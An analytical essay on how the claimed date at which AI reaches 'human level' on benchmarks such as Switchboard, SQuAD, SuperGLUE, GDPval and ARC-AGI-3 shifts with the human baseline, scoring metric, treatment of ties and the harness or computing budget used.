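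Switchboard is a collection of recorded telephone calls in which strangers discuss an assigned topic. The usual metric is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in a reference transcript. The standard test, from 2000, has a Switchboard part of about two hours and a CallHome part with calls between friends and relatives.

For years the accepted human error rate on Switchboard was 4%. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015) used this figure when IBM's system had an error rate of 8.0%. But when researchers at Microsoft looked for the figure's origin, they found only a reference to a "personal communication", with no supporting data.

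*Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) describes how Microsoft researchers measured the human error rate themselves. Microsoft already sent recordings to a transcription company every week, and one week the researchers added the test recordings without telling the company. One person transcribed each recording and a second corrected the transcript. The human error rate was 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome.

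Microsoft announced "human parity" in October 2016, when its system's error rate on Switchboard was 5.9%, the same as the human rate. Its paper can be dated to 17 October from The Next Web's *Microsoft’s speech recognition is now just as accurate as humans* (2016). In a revised version of the paper from February 2017, the system's error rate was 5.8%, or about 20 fewer errors than humans in 21,400 words, a difference that was not statistically significant.

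IBM's researchers thought a 5.9% error rate seemed high for people. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) had a company called Appen transcribe the same recordings again. These transcribers knew about the experiment. Appen chose them for their past work and taught them the conventions of the reference transcripts. Three people each transcribed everything, listening three or four times, and a senior colleague checked their work. Their error rates on Switchboard were 6.1%, 5.3% and 5.7% before the check, and 5.6%, 5.1% and 5.2% after it. IBM took the best of these, 5.1%, as the human level. IBM's system had reached 5.5%, so Saon and colleagues concluded machines had not yet achieved parity.

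The two human figures differ partly because of effort and partly because of selection. Before the check, the three transcribers averaged 5.7%, close to Microsoft's 5.9%. The check lowered the average to 5.3%, and choosing the best person after seeing the scores lowered the human figure to 5.1%. IBM's system had already beaten the unchecked average, so a 5.7% threshold would put the crossing date in March 2017, the month of IBM's paper.

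Context seems to matter more on CallHome, where the best of IBM's transcribers had an error rate of 6.8%, compared with the 11.3% Microsoft had measured. Stolcke and Droppo (2017), in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, suggest that this is because IBM's transcribers could hear the whole conversation. Microsoft's transcribers heard short segments with one speaker at a time, as its speech system did. That makes the comparison fairer in one sense, but it takes away context that people are good at using. Friends and relatives leave a lot unsaid, and a listener who has heard the previous minute can often work out an unclear word.

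Saon and colleagues also objected that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers appear in the training data, so a system could learn their voices. Stolcke and Droppo checked this against the human transcripts. Their system made more errors on the four new speakers (7.5% against 5.9%), but so did the human transcribers (7.7% against 6.0%), who had not been trained on any of the speakers. The four new speakers were probably harder to understand, though four is too few to rule out that the system gained some advantage from hearing the others in training.

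*The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, August 2017) reported an error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard. Microsoft accepted the other group's human figure as the new target and announced that its system had reached it. The stricter baseline moved the crossing date from October 2016 to August 2017. The 2017 system was tested only on the Switchboard part, so the result does not show that it reached the 6.8% for CallHome. Its error rate was also still above the old 4% figure.

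Even 5.1% is not a fixed limit on human performance. An earlier study of similar calls found that very careful transcribers disagreed on 4.1% to 4.5% of words, and quick ones on 9.6%. Stolcke and Droppo call human performance a "moving target", since one could always add more transcribers or let them discuss difficult words, and they ask where to draw the line on human effort. In 2016, Microsoft used the ordinary work of a professional service as its standard, which is sensible for a company deciding whether to use software for the same job. IBM's standard is better for finding out whether people can still do something that machines can't.

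Researchers were still working on this test several years later. *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022) cites a paper that claims "super-human performance" on conversational speech.

### Chinese–English news and the unit of comparison

In March 2018, Microsoft claimed parity with people in translating news from Chinese into English. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan et al., 2018) presented the evidence. Bilingual crowdworkers rated single sentences translated by the machine and by human translators. Parity meant no statistically significant difference between the two sets of ratings, rather than a fixed human score. Ratings can meet this definition because the translations are equally good or because the raters can't see the difference.

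Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, had professional translators compare the same system's output with a human translation, either one sentence at a time or as whole documents. The translators judged either how faithful the English was to the Chinese or how well it read. For faithfulness, they had no significant preference between single sentences but clearly preferred the human version of whole documents. For readability, they preferred the human version in both cases, and more strongly for documents. Raters who see only one sentence at a time can't notice inconsistencies between sentences, such as a company's name being translated differently from one sentence to the next.

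Many of the Chinese sentences in the test had themselves been translated from English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, and the machine only had to turn it back into English. When *Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral et al., 2018) looked only at texts first written in Chinese, the human translations were significantly better than the machine's. The paper also found that professional translators saw a larger gap between human and machine than non-experts did.

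Both studies evaluated Microsoft's March 2018 system, so they can show that the parity claim depended on the test conditions, but not when a later system would have passed a stricter test. The organisers of the yearly contest that had supplied the news texts soon began using texts originally written in the source language and showing raters more of the surrounding document. Later contest results are therefore not directly comparable with the result for which Microsoft claimed parity.

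### Whether to keep the old date

One option is to keep the date that follows from the baseline people accepted at the time. AI Impacts did this in 2020, when it gave 2015 as the year AI passed the trained human level on ImageNet. According to Karlsson, Stanford's AI Index did the same in 2024. An advantage is that nobody could have chosen the baseline with the machine's score in mind. This is also the right date for settling a forecast that named the old threshold, and for explaining why people at the time thought something had changed.

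The drawback is that readers take "human level" as a claim about people. Karlsson complains that Nature's news service turned the AI Index's claim about a benchmark into a claim that AI beats humans at image classification. He is right that the 2015 result couldn't support this. His own conclusion that AI is "far, far from human performance" is also poorly supported for later systems, since the human comparison he cites used models from 2020 and earlier.

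The other option is to re-date the crossing using the better baseline. This makes more sense for claims about ability, and for estimates of how quickly AI moves through the range of human skill. AI Impacts calculated that AI took three years to get from the untrained to the trained level on ImageNet, from 2012 to 2015. If the trained level is that of the people in Shankar and colleagues, the end of that period moves to somewhere between 2019 and 2022, and three years becomes seven to ten. (The starting date might change too, because nobody has measured untrained people with the new metric.)

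How difficult it is to re-date a crossing depends on what changed. On Switchboard, only the threshold h was new, so one could read the new date off the existing machine scores. On ImageNet, the metric changed too, so Shankar and colleagues had to score the old models again. A test with new images or whole documents is arguably a different benchmark, with its own crossing date rather than a correction to the old one.

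A more serious worry is that people mostly re-measure a baseline when a machine has just beaten it. If they then keep looking for better-trained or more careful humans, the date can move later every time. The new measurements can still be correct, and a careful study done beforehand would presumably have found the same human abilities. But disputed benchmarks will tend to have stricter baselines than undisputed ones, which makes their dates hard to compare. Revisions can also lower the baseline, as the crowd average did on ARC-AGI-1.

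When a human baseline is revised, it seems best for most purposes to keep both dates and state the baseline for each. On ImageNet, a system beat one trained annotator's top-5 error in February 2015, and models reached the average multi-label accuracy of five highly trained people in about 2020. Someone checking an old forecast needs the 2015 date, while someone asking when machines became as good as careful people at labelling these photographs should use the 2020 date.

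## Which score has to pass: metrics, ties and subtasks

A new human baseline changes only the threshold, but a new scoring rule can change both the human score and the machine score, because the same answers earn different marks under different rules. The same results can therefore be above the human level on one metric and below it on another.

### Exact match and word overlap on SQuAD

In the SQuAD reading test, the answer to each question is a stretch of text in a given paragraph, and people often disagree about exactly where it starts and ends. SQuAD has two metrics, which treat such disagreements differently. Exact match accepts only the words of a reference answer, ignoring punctuation and articles such as "the". F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If P is the share of the words in an answer that also appear in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's words that appear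 in the answer, then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Each question gets the F1 for whichever reference answer fits best, and the final score is the average over all questions.

One question in *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) is where water droplets collide with ice crystals, and the reference answer is "within a cloud". If that were the only reference, a system that answered "a cloud" would score 0 on exact match. Once articles are removed, the system's one word is correct (P = 1) and covers half of the reference (R = 1/2), so its F1 is 2/3.

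The human baseline compares one person's answers with the other people's, whereas an AI system can match anyone's. The system therefore has one more answer it can match on each question.

On SQuAD 1.1, the two metrics, exact match and F1, give crossing dates almost nine months apart. Stanford University's leaderboard lists human scores of 82.3% on exact match and 91.2% on F1. Microsoft's r-net+ passed the human exact-match score with 82.65% on 3 January 2018, and Alibaba's SLQA+ followed two days later with 82.44%. Both were more than two and a half points short on F1. Microsoft's nlnet nearly matched the human F1 score on 9 September, with 91.202% against 91.221%, a gap of about two questions out of 9,533. A later version passed it on 26 September with 91.68%. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) uses the September crossing date.

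People and machines also made different kinds of errors. People failed to match a reference exactly on 17.7% of questions, but F1 gave them 8.9 points of partial credit on those questions, about 50% of what was available. The same calculation for r-net+ gives about 34%. People's misses were more often slightly longer or shorter versions of the right answer than r-net+'s were. Exact match partly measures knowledge of where crowdworkers tended to start and end their answers, which a system can learn from the 87,599 training questions. F1 is therefore probably the better metric for deciding when machines first found answers as well as people did, although it isn't a test of reading in general.

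The human scores on both metrics have also varied. The 2016 paper gave lower scores for version 1.0 of the test. *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a rival reading test, reported a still lower F1, measured with a different method. Comparing all of these scores with the version 1.1 leaderboard gives five possible dates.

| Human score | Where it comes from | First listed result at or above it | Date |
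|---|---|---|---|
| 80.7% F1 | *NewsQA* | 81.3%, IBM | 24 January 2017 |
| 77.0% exact match | 2016 SQuAD paper | 77.8%, Harbin Institute of Technology and iFLYTEK | 25 July 2017 |
| 86.8% F1 | 2016 SQuAD paper | 87.4%, Allen Institute for AI | 17 November 2017 |
| 82.3% exact match | Leaderboard | 82.65%, Microsoft | 3 January 2018 |
| 91.2% F1 | Leaderboard | 91.7%, Microsoft | 26 September 2018 |

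The choice of metric doesn't always matter. On SQuAD 2.0, which added unanswerable questions, a single system passed the human scores on both metrics on 20 March 2019. But its F1 was 89.474%, only just above the human F1 of 89.452%. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) rounds the human figure to 89.5%. Anyone who compared the system's unrounded score with that figure would conclude that it had just missed, and the next candidate didn't appear until 20 July.

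### Averages and subtasks on GLUE and SuperGLUE

GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, combines nine English language tasks into one score. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) explain in *SuperGLUE* that both benchmarks weight every task equally because their creators had no fair way to decide which tasks should count for more. If a task has two metrics, the benchmarks average those first.

*Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) reports a human average of 87.1 on GLUE, based on the majority vote of five crowdworkers on up to 500 examples from each task. When it was written in late May 2019, the best system averaged 83.9. Microsoft reported that its MT-DNN model passed the human average on 6 June, with 87.6. By early July the best system averaged 88.4, but it beat the human score on only four of the nine tasks. If "human level" had meant beating the human score on most tasks, AI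 would not have reached it by then.

When a score averages nine tasks, one unusual task can decide the result. WNLI tests whether a system can tell what a pronoun refers to, and in May no system on the leaderboard had beaten the 65.1% scored by always giving the most common answer. By July, machine performance had risen to 90.4%. That increase adds 2.8 points to a nine-task average, more than twice the 1.3 points by which the July record exceeded the human average.

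The human average was also sensitive to one task, QQP, which involves deciding whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. People scored 80.4% on accuracy and 59.5% on F1, well below the best system's 89.6% and 72.7%. Nangia and Bowman found it hard to write short instructions that matched the official labels, and their workers saw 20 examples, while the systems were trained on 364,000. If people had equalled the best system on QQP, the human average would have been about 88.3. MT-DNN would then have fallen short of it in June, and the July record would have passed it by 0.1 points.

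SuperGLUE has eight scored tasks and a human average of 89.8. *DeBERTa* (2020) reports that a single version of Microsoft's DeBERTa language model scored 89.9 as of 29 December 2020, and a combination of several models scored 90.3 as of 6 January 2021. Google's T5 + Meena scored 90.2. VentureBeat's *AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance* described DeBERTa and T5 + Meena as the first to pass the human baselines, but people still led on five of the eight tasks.

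| Task | What the test-taker has to do | People | DeBERTa (combined) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Answer a yes-or-no question about a passage | 89.0 | 90.4 |
| MultiRC | Mark all the correct answers to a question about a paragraph | 66.9 | 76.0 |
| ReCoRD | Fill in a missing name using a news article | 91.5 | 94.3 |
| CB | Judge whether a text supports a claim mentioned in it | 97.4 | 96.7 |
| COPA | Choose the likelier cause or effect | 100.0 | 98.4 |
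| RTE | Judge whether one statement follows from another | 93.6 | 93.2 |
| WiC | Judge whether a word has the same meaning twice | 80.0 | 77.5 |
| WSC | Work out what a pronoun refers to | 100.0 | 95.9 |
| **Average** | | **89.8** | **90.3** |

DeBERTa's lead depends on MultiRC. Without that task, people would average 93.1 and DeBERTa 92.3. The human score on MultiRC is low partly because one of its two metrics counts a question as right only if every answer option is marked correctly. People did this for 51.9% of questions.

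A rule that AI must reach the human score on every task would give a much later date, if it gave one at all. Tedeschi, Declerck and colleagues list the five best systems of early 2023, and people still outscored all five on COPA, WSC and WiC. People scored 100% on COPA and WSC, so a system can tie with them but never beat them. The human scores came from a sample of 100 examples, whereas a system has to get all 500 COPA questions and all 146 WSC questions right to tie. The best systems made about three mistakes on COPA and two on WSC. It would be odd to conclude from so few mistakes that they lacked human-level ability, especially if any of the official answers were wrong.

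Shavrina and Malykh (2021), in *How not to Lie with a Benchmark*, argue that subtask scores should be combined using the geometric mean (multiply n scores together and take the nth root) rather than the ordinary average. The geometric mean penalises very low scores more heavily. By their calculation, people still ranked first on SuperGLUE in May 2021, with 88.7 against DeBERTa's 87.6.

Shavrina and Malykh's ranking puts people ahead of DeBERTa because it includes SuperGLUE's two diagnostic sets, not because it uses the geometric mean. SuperGLUE provides these sets for analysing errors and leaves them out of its official score. People did better than DeBERTa on both, by 9.9 and 6.0 points, and with them included, people also lead on the ordinary average, by 89.4 to 88.3. On the eight official tasks alone, DeBERTa leads on the geometric mean by 89.9 to 89.1. This lead is slightly bigger than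 the one on the ordinary average, because people's low score on MultiRC pulls their geometric mean down further.

The official average is still the right basis for a claim about the SuperGLUE score, since its creators fixed the rule before any system came close to the human score. It is much weaker evidence that AI understood language as well as people in early 2021. Anyone judging that claim would want to know at least that people still led on five of the eight tasks, and by how much.

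### Wins and ties on GDPval

GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI, compares a model's work directly with a human professional's, so there is no separate human score to pass. As Epoch AI describes it, the benchmark has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and each requires a piece of work such as a document, spreadsheet or presentation. An expert in the field sees the task and two unlabelled pieces of work, one by the model and one by the professional, and ranks them. The result is a win, a tie or a loss for the model.

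It seems natural to say that a model has reached the human level when it scores 50%, but this depends on how ties count. Let W, T and L be the shares of wins, ties and losses, which add up to 100%. The score is

W + cT

where c is the credit for a tie. A "wins or ties" score sets c to 1, and a score that counts only wins sets it to 0.

Suppose a model is exactly as good as the professionals, winning 40% of comparisons, losing 40% and tying 20%. It scores 60% if ties count as wins, 40% if only wins count, and 50% only if ties get half credit (c = 1/2). With a 50% threshold, counting ties in full is therefore too lenient for a claim of equality, and counting only wins is too strict. A model with 35% wins, 20% ties and 45% losses would pass with 55% if ties counted in full, even though the experts preferred the professionals' work more often.

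OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, from March 2026, reports that GPT-5.4 matched or exceeded professionals in 83.0% of comparisons, compared with 70.9% for GPT-5.2. Both models are therefore far above 50% when ties count as successes. The announcement doesn't separate wins from ties, but one can calculate how many ties would make each model fail a stricter rule.

| Model | Wins or ties | Losses | Passes 50% with half credit if ties are at most | Passes 50% on wins alone if ties are at most |
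|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | 17.0% | 66.0% | 33.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | 29.1% | 41.8% | 20.9% |

If ties earn half credit, GPT-5.4 would fail only if it tied in about two-thirds of all comparisons. That seems very unlikely for work as varied as spreadsheets and presentations, so the experts almost certainly preferred its work more often than the professionals'. GPT-5.2 probably passes with half credit too. If only wins count, its result is uncertain, because a tie rate of around 20% would put it at the threshold.

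The public GDPval leaderboard reports both a win rate and a wins-plus-ties rate. Epoch AI's chart shows the win rate by default, while OpenAI's headline number includes ties. The same results could therefore put a model above 50% in its developer's announcement and below 50% on Epoch AI's chart.

An overall GDPval score is an average, like the scores on GLUE and SuperGLUE, so a model that beats professionals in 83% of comparisons could still lose most of those in a few of the 44 occupations. OpenAI notes that the test is limited to one-shot work, so it leaves out jobs that require building up context or improving work over several drafts. Passing 50% would show that a model's single attempt is competitive with a professional's finished work on these tasks, a narrower claim than being able to do the whole job.

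Some results based on the same tasks can't give a crossing date. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* uses Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player will beat the other. It sets the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600 points, and Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866. On the standard Elo scale, a lead of 266 points corresponds to an expected score of about 82%. That figure isn't comparable to GPT-5.4's 83.0%, because the opponent is another model rather than a professional. To turn such ratings into a claim about the human level, someone would have to rate the professionals' work on the same scale.

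## What counts as the system: models, harnesses and computing budgets

In the formula for the crossing date, S is the best score achieved by a system, meaning a model together with the memory, tools, attempts and computation it had during the test. Changing any of these can change the score even if the model stays the same. For example, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses and published scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on 3 September 2026. Whether Astra had reached the human level depends on which harness counts and on the human baseline, which ARC Prize had changed earlier that year.

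### How ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell, but nobody explains the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels, and later levels build on what the player learned in earlier ones. ARC Prize has published 25 of the games, uses 55 semi-private ones to test commercial models, and keeps the remaining 55 for its competition.

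The score rewards players for finishing levels in few actions, because someone who works out a game quickly doesn't need to try everything. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think for as long as it likes between moves. If a player finishes a level in a actions, and the human baseline for that level is h actions, ARC Prize now calculates

level score = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

A player who matches the baseline gets 100% for the level. One who needs twice as many actions gets 25%, and one who needs ten times as many gets 1%. The game score is the average of the level scores, weighted by level number. A player can't make up for unfinished levels elsewhere, so someone who finishes only the first four levels of a five-level game gets at most 10/15, or 66.7%. The total score is the average over all games, with a maximum of 100%.

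The cap of 1.15 lets a player make up for a slow level with fast ones. Suppose a system finishes all five levels of a game, taking twice the baseline number of actions on level 3 and well under the baseline on the others. Its score is

(1.15 × (1 + 2 + 4 + 5) + 0.25 × 3) / 15 = 97%

If the slow level had been level 1, the system would have scored 100%. A system can therefore get a perfect score while being slower than people on a few levels. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* isn't strictly correct when it says that a score of 100% means an AI matched or beat the human baseline on every level.

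### Two official baselines and an average tester

Under the official scoring when the benchmark launched in March 2026, h was the second-lowest number of actions a first-time player had needed for the level, and the cap was 1. ARC Prize later based h on the median player instead and raised the cap to 1.15. The 20 April version of the benchmark's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3*, already gives the median as the official baseline.

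ARC Prize gave two reasons for the change. In at least one game, players had to make an early choice blindly, and a wrong guess could make the lowest action count impossible, so a tight baseline partly measured luck. Players could also easily beat the baseline on nearly every level and still score below 100% because they did badly on one.

ARC Prize estimates that the changes added about half a percentage point to the scores of both people and AI. This estimate probably understates how much the changes help a strong system, because the best models scored below 1% at launch, and a more lenient baseline can't add much to the score of a system that finishes hardly any levels.

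On some levels, the new baseline is the same as the old one. ARC Prize uses the "upper median", which is the third-best result if four or five people finished the level, but the second-best if only two or three did. In five of the 25 public games, only two or three people finished the last level, which carries the most weight.

The median number of actions, which ARC Prize uses to calculate scores, leaves out people who gave up, so it doesn't describe a typical tester. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48%. ARC Prize's own data make this plausible. Testers finished the whole game in 145 of the 342 attempts on the public games, or 42%, and those who gave up scored nothing on the remaining levels.

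ARC Prize also says that humans can solve 100% of the games. As with ARC-AGI-2, this means that at least two people solved each one. At launch, ARC Prize compared this figure with AI scores of less than 1%, but those scores measured efficiency. A fairer comparison would have been the average tester's score of about 48% against the best model's 0.37%, still a huge gap.

The human action counts are probably higher than they needed to be, because testers earned $5 for each game they solved and nothing extra for using fewer actions. This doesn't clearly favour the models, though, because according to OpenAI they aren't told how they will be scored either.

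### What the model remembers between moves

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best model at the time, scored only 7.8% on the official leaderboard. This puzzled OpenAI, because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI's researchers looked at its attempts and traced much of the trouble to how the official harness handled memory.

On every turn, the harness sent the model the current grid and a record of earlier turns. The model reasoned privately, then wrote a short reply ending with an action, which the harness carried out. The harness kept the reply in the record but deleted the private reasoning. If Sol worked out on its tenth move that a yellow tile opens a door, it had to work this out again on the eleventh unless it had included the finding in its reply.

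The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, which OpenAI calls rolling truncation. A single grid has 4,096 cells, so the conversation could hold at most about 42 grids. People need about 50 actions to finish one of the levels in the public games, so the harness could drop the start of a level before a model reached the end.

OpenAI changed both settings. With **retained reasoning**, the model's private reasoning stays in the conversation, so on the eleventh move the model can still read what it concluded on the tenth. With **compaction**, a summary replaces a conversation that grows too long. The model loses some detail but can keep the rules it has discovered. On the public games, the two settings together raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much text.

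ARC Prize then tested Astra on the semi-private games with both harnesses. Its Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses the memory features the model's developer designed for it, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize ran Astra in each harness at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks.

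| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
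| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

The choice of harness affected the score more than reasoning effort did. The lowest score with the Provider Adapter was 96.7%, with no reasoning effort, which was 34 points above the highest score with the Standard harness. The Provider Adapter was also cheaper at every setting. With both harnesses, the run at maximum effort cost the least, presumably because a model that learns a game sooner makes fewer moves.

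Oddly, Astra scored twice as high with the Standard harness at no reasoning effort as at low effort. A model without private reasoning may do more of its thinking in its replies, which the Standard harness keeps. But each score comes from a single run, so some of the difference could be chance.

ARC Prize based its claim that Astra surpassed human parity on results with the Provider Adapter harness. With this harness at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median finisher on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

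### Whether the memory belongs to the system

OpenAI argues that the generic harness prevents its models from keeping their reasoning during a task, which they rely on. It trains them to work this way, and they do so in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product. A score without this memory would then be a poor measure of what the models do in normal use.

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a fair way to compare models from different companies, and believes that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games with it. In its technical report, ARC Prize also raises a concern about harnesses that contain human insight. Before launch, it hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on public games that the researchers hadn't seen. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on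 a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. ARC Prize concluded that such results partly measure the work of the people who built the harness.

This is a good objection to harnesses made for the benchmark, but it hardly applies to retained reasoning and compaction. Those settings contain no advice about the games, and they worked on 55 games that OpenAI hadn't seen. François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles and co-founded ARC Prize, made much the same distinction. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings open to all users of a company's API (the service through which developers run its models). He acknowledged that this could make companies' results less comparable, but thought that was acceptable if the settings and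 costs are clearly reported. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

The human testers could remember their own thoughts from one move to the next, so a model that can do the same seems closer to their situation than one that has to start afresh every turn. The Provider Adapter therefore seems the better condition for determining when an AI system first learned these games as efficiently as people. The Standard harness is more useful for comparing models with each other or tracking progress under fixed conditions.

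TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that OpenAI sells a model, whereas an assembled system scored the 99.9%. This is a fair point about the headline, but as the article also says, the settings are documented features any developer can use, so a customer could assemble much the same system.

Mixing the two conditions is harder to defend. The table in OpenAI's launch announcement puts Astra's 99.9% next to 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, although only Astra had the memory settings. A footnote mentions Astra's harness, but TNW admits that its early coverage repeated the comparison with Sol without this caveat. With the Standard harness for both models, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

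The earlier claim that Sol had beaten Opus 5, by 38.3% to 30.2%, also relied on scores from different sets of games. Sol's score came from the public games and Opus 5's from the official leaderboard, which uses the semi-private ones. ARC Prize has given conflicting accounts of which set is harder. Its technical report describes the private games as significantly more difficult, while its testing policy states that the public games are harder than the semi-private ones. Sol's results fit the technical report better, since with the official harness it scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the leaderboard. If other models also score lower on the semi-private games, the comparison favored Sol.

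### Harnesses that let the model write code

Some harnesses give the model tools as well as memory. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95%, compared with its official score of 30.16%. Strands Agents makes open-source software for building AI agents. Its harness saves the current grid and the full history of the game to files. The model can search these files, write and run programs to test its ideas, and then submit a list of moves. It wrote 734 scripts during the test.

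Strands Agents doesn't say which set of games it used, but it was almost certainly the public one. The post mentions 25 games, the size of the public set, and according to *Schema* (2026), a paper on another system for playing these games, ARC Prize doesn't release the semi-private and private games for general academic use. The gap between 30.16% and 99.95% therefore reflects a change of games as well as harness.

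The harness probably still made a big difference. When Opus 5's official results came out, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported that models had solved a total of six of the 25 public games. With the Strands harness, Opus 5 finished every level of all 25.

This result still can't establish a crossing date. Anyone can study the public games, and ARC Prize has released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves. If any harness were allowed and the public games counted, that program would have "reached the human level" without any AI. Strands Agents describes its harness as the one developers use in ordinary products, but the code it shows includes parts written for this benchmark, such as a format for submitting game moves, so the harness would probably not qualify under Chollet's rule.

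Writing code also gives the model help that the human testers lacked. ARC Prize tried Astra with PRO-LONG, the research harness on which Strands Agents built its own. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. The testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. Measuring the two together would suit a benchmark of office work, where people use software too, but it doesn't match the conditions behind this human baseline.

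### Repeated attempts and computing budgets

A system can also raise its score by trying more than once. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, while Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%.

The gain from extra attempts depends on whether a model fails the same tasks each time. If Sol's failures had been independent, with the same chance of success on every task, four attempts would have solved about 96% of the tasks. Sol actually solved 68.7%, so it probably failed mostly on the same tasks each time. Repeated attempts are also less useful in practice if nobody can tell which one succeeded. Checking may be easy for a puzzle or a piece of software, but a user who gets four different answers to a medical question still has to choose one.

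One way to choose a final answer is to take a vote among several attempts. In December 2023, Google announced that its Gemini Ultra model had passed the estimated expert score on the multiple-choice test MMLU. Google had the model reason through each question many times, then used the most common answer if enough attempts agreed and the model's ordinary single answer if they didn't. With a standard prompt and one answer per question, Gemini Ultra scored below that estimate. Google published both scores, so the crossing would fall in December 2023 on a chart that includes any prompting method, but would come with a later model on a chart limited to the standard prompt.

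The amount of computation made a similar difference for ARC-AGI-1. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3-preview scored 75.7% on the semi-private puzzles within ARC Prize's $10,000 limit. With 172 times as much computation it scored 87.5%, according to a statement by Chollet that Willison (2024) reproduces. The threshold for ARC Prize's grand prize was 85%, which the model passed only with the larger budget. With either budget, it scored above the lower of the benchmark's two human baselines and below the higher one.

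ARC Prize's testing policy still sets a limit of $10,000 per run, and in July 2026 its *Leaderboard* showed only systems that cost less than that. All twelve Astra runs cost more than $17,000, so if the limit had been applied strictly, Astra would have had no official score on ARC-AGI-3. The limit makes sense for a small non-profit, but a crossing date that depends on it would partly reflect the price of computation, because a model could "reach the human level" simply when its developer cut prices.

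Astra's result would not support a claim of human-level cost. Its 99.9% run cost about $342 for each of the 55 games, roughly 20 times as much as human testers, who cost about $13 per game they attempted, plus $5 if they solved it. ARC-AGI-3's score measures how much experience of a game a player needs and doesn't include the cost of the thinking.

At launch, ARC Prize also stopped a model once it had used five times the human number of actions on a level. A level that took more actions than this would have earned less than 4% anyway, so the direct loss is tiny. But a model that is stopped on level 2 can't go on to levels 3, 4 and 5, where most of the points are. The limit could therefore substantially lower the score of a model that is slow to learn a game but eventually does.

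### Dates for the human level on ARC-AGI-3

By December 2026, newer models had improved on Astra's results. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports figures that ARC Prize released on 4 December. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the Provider Adapter, the first model to do so, and 70.3% with the Standard harness. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with the Provider Adapter and 49.8% with the Standard harness. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score with the Standard harness, 81.2%.

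| Human level | Harness | First result found at or above it | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48% (estimated average tester) | Standard | 62.7%, GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 |
| Median action count on most levels | Provider Adapter | Fewer actions on 96% of levels, GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 |
| Score of 100% | Provider Adapter | 100%, GPT-6.2 Astra | By 4 December 2026 |
| Score of 100% | Standard | None; the best score is 81.2%, by Claude Fable 5.2 | Not reached by 4 December 2026 |

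The first row compares a human score on the public games with a machine score on the semi-private ones. If the semi-private games are harder for people too, the average tester would score below 48% on them, and Astra's result would still be above the human level. Opus 5 would have reached the human level first, in July, only if that average were 30% or lower.

The second and third rows are about three months apart because Astra was 0.1 points short of 100% in September. The score is an average over 55 games, so losing five or six points on a single game is enough to cause that shortfall. The action counts are better evidence, and they support ARC Prize's judgement that Astra had already passed the median finisher in September.

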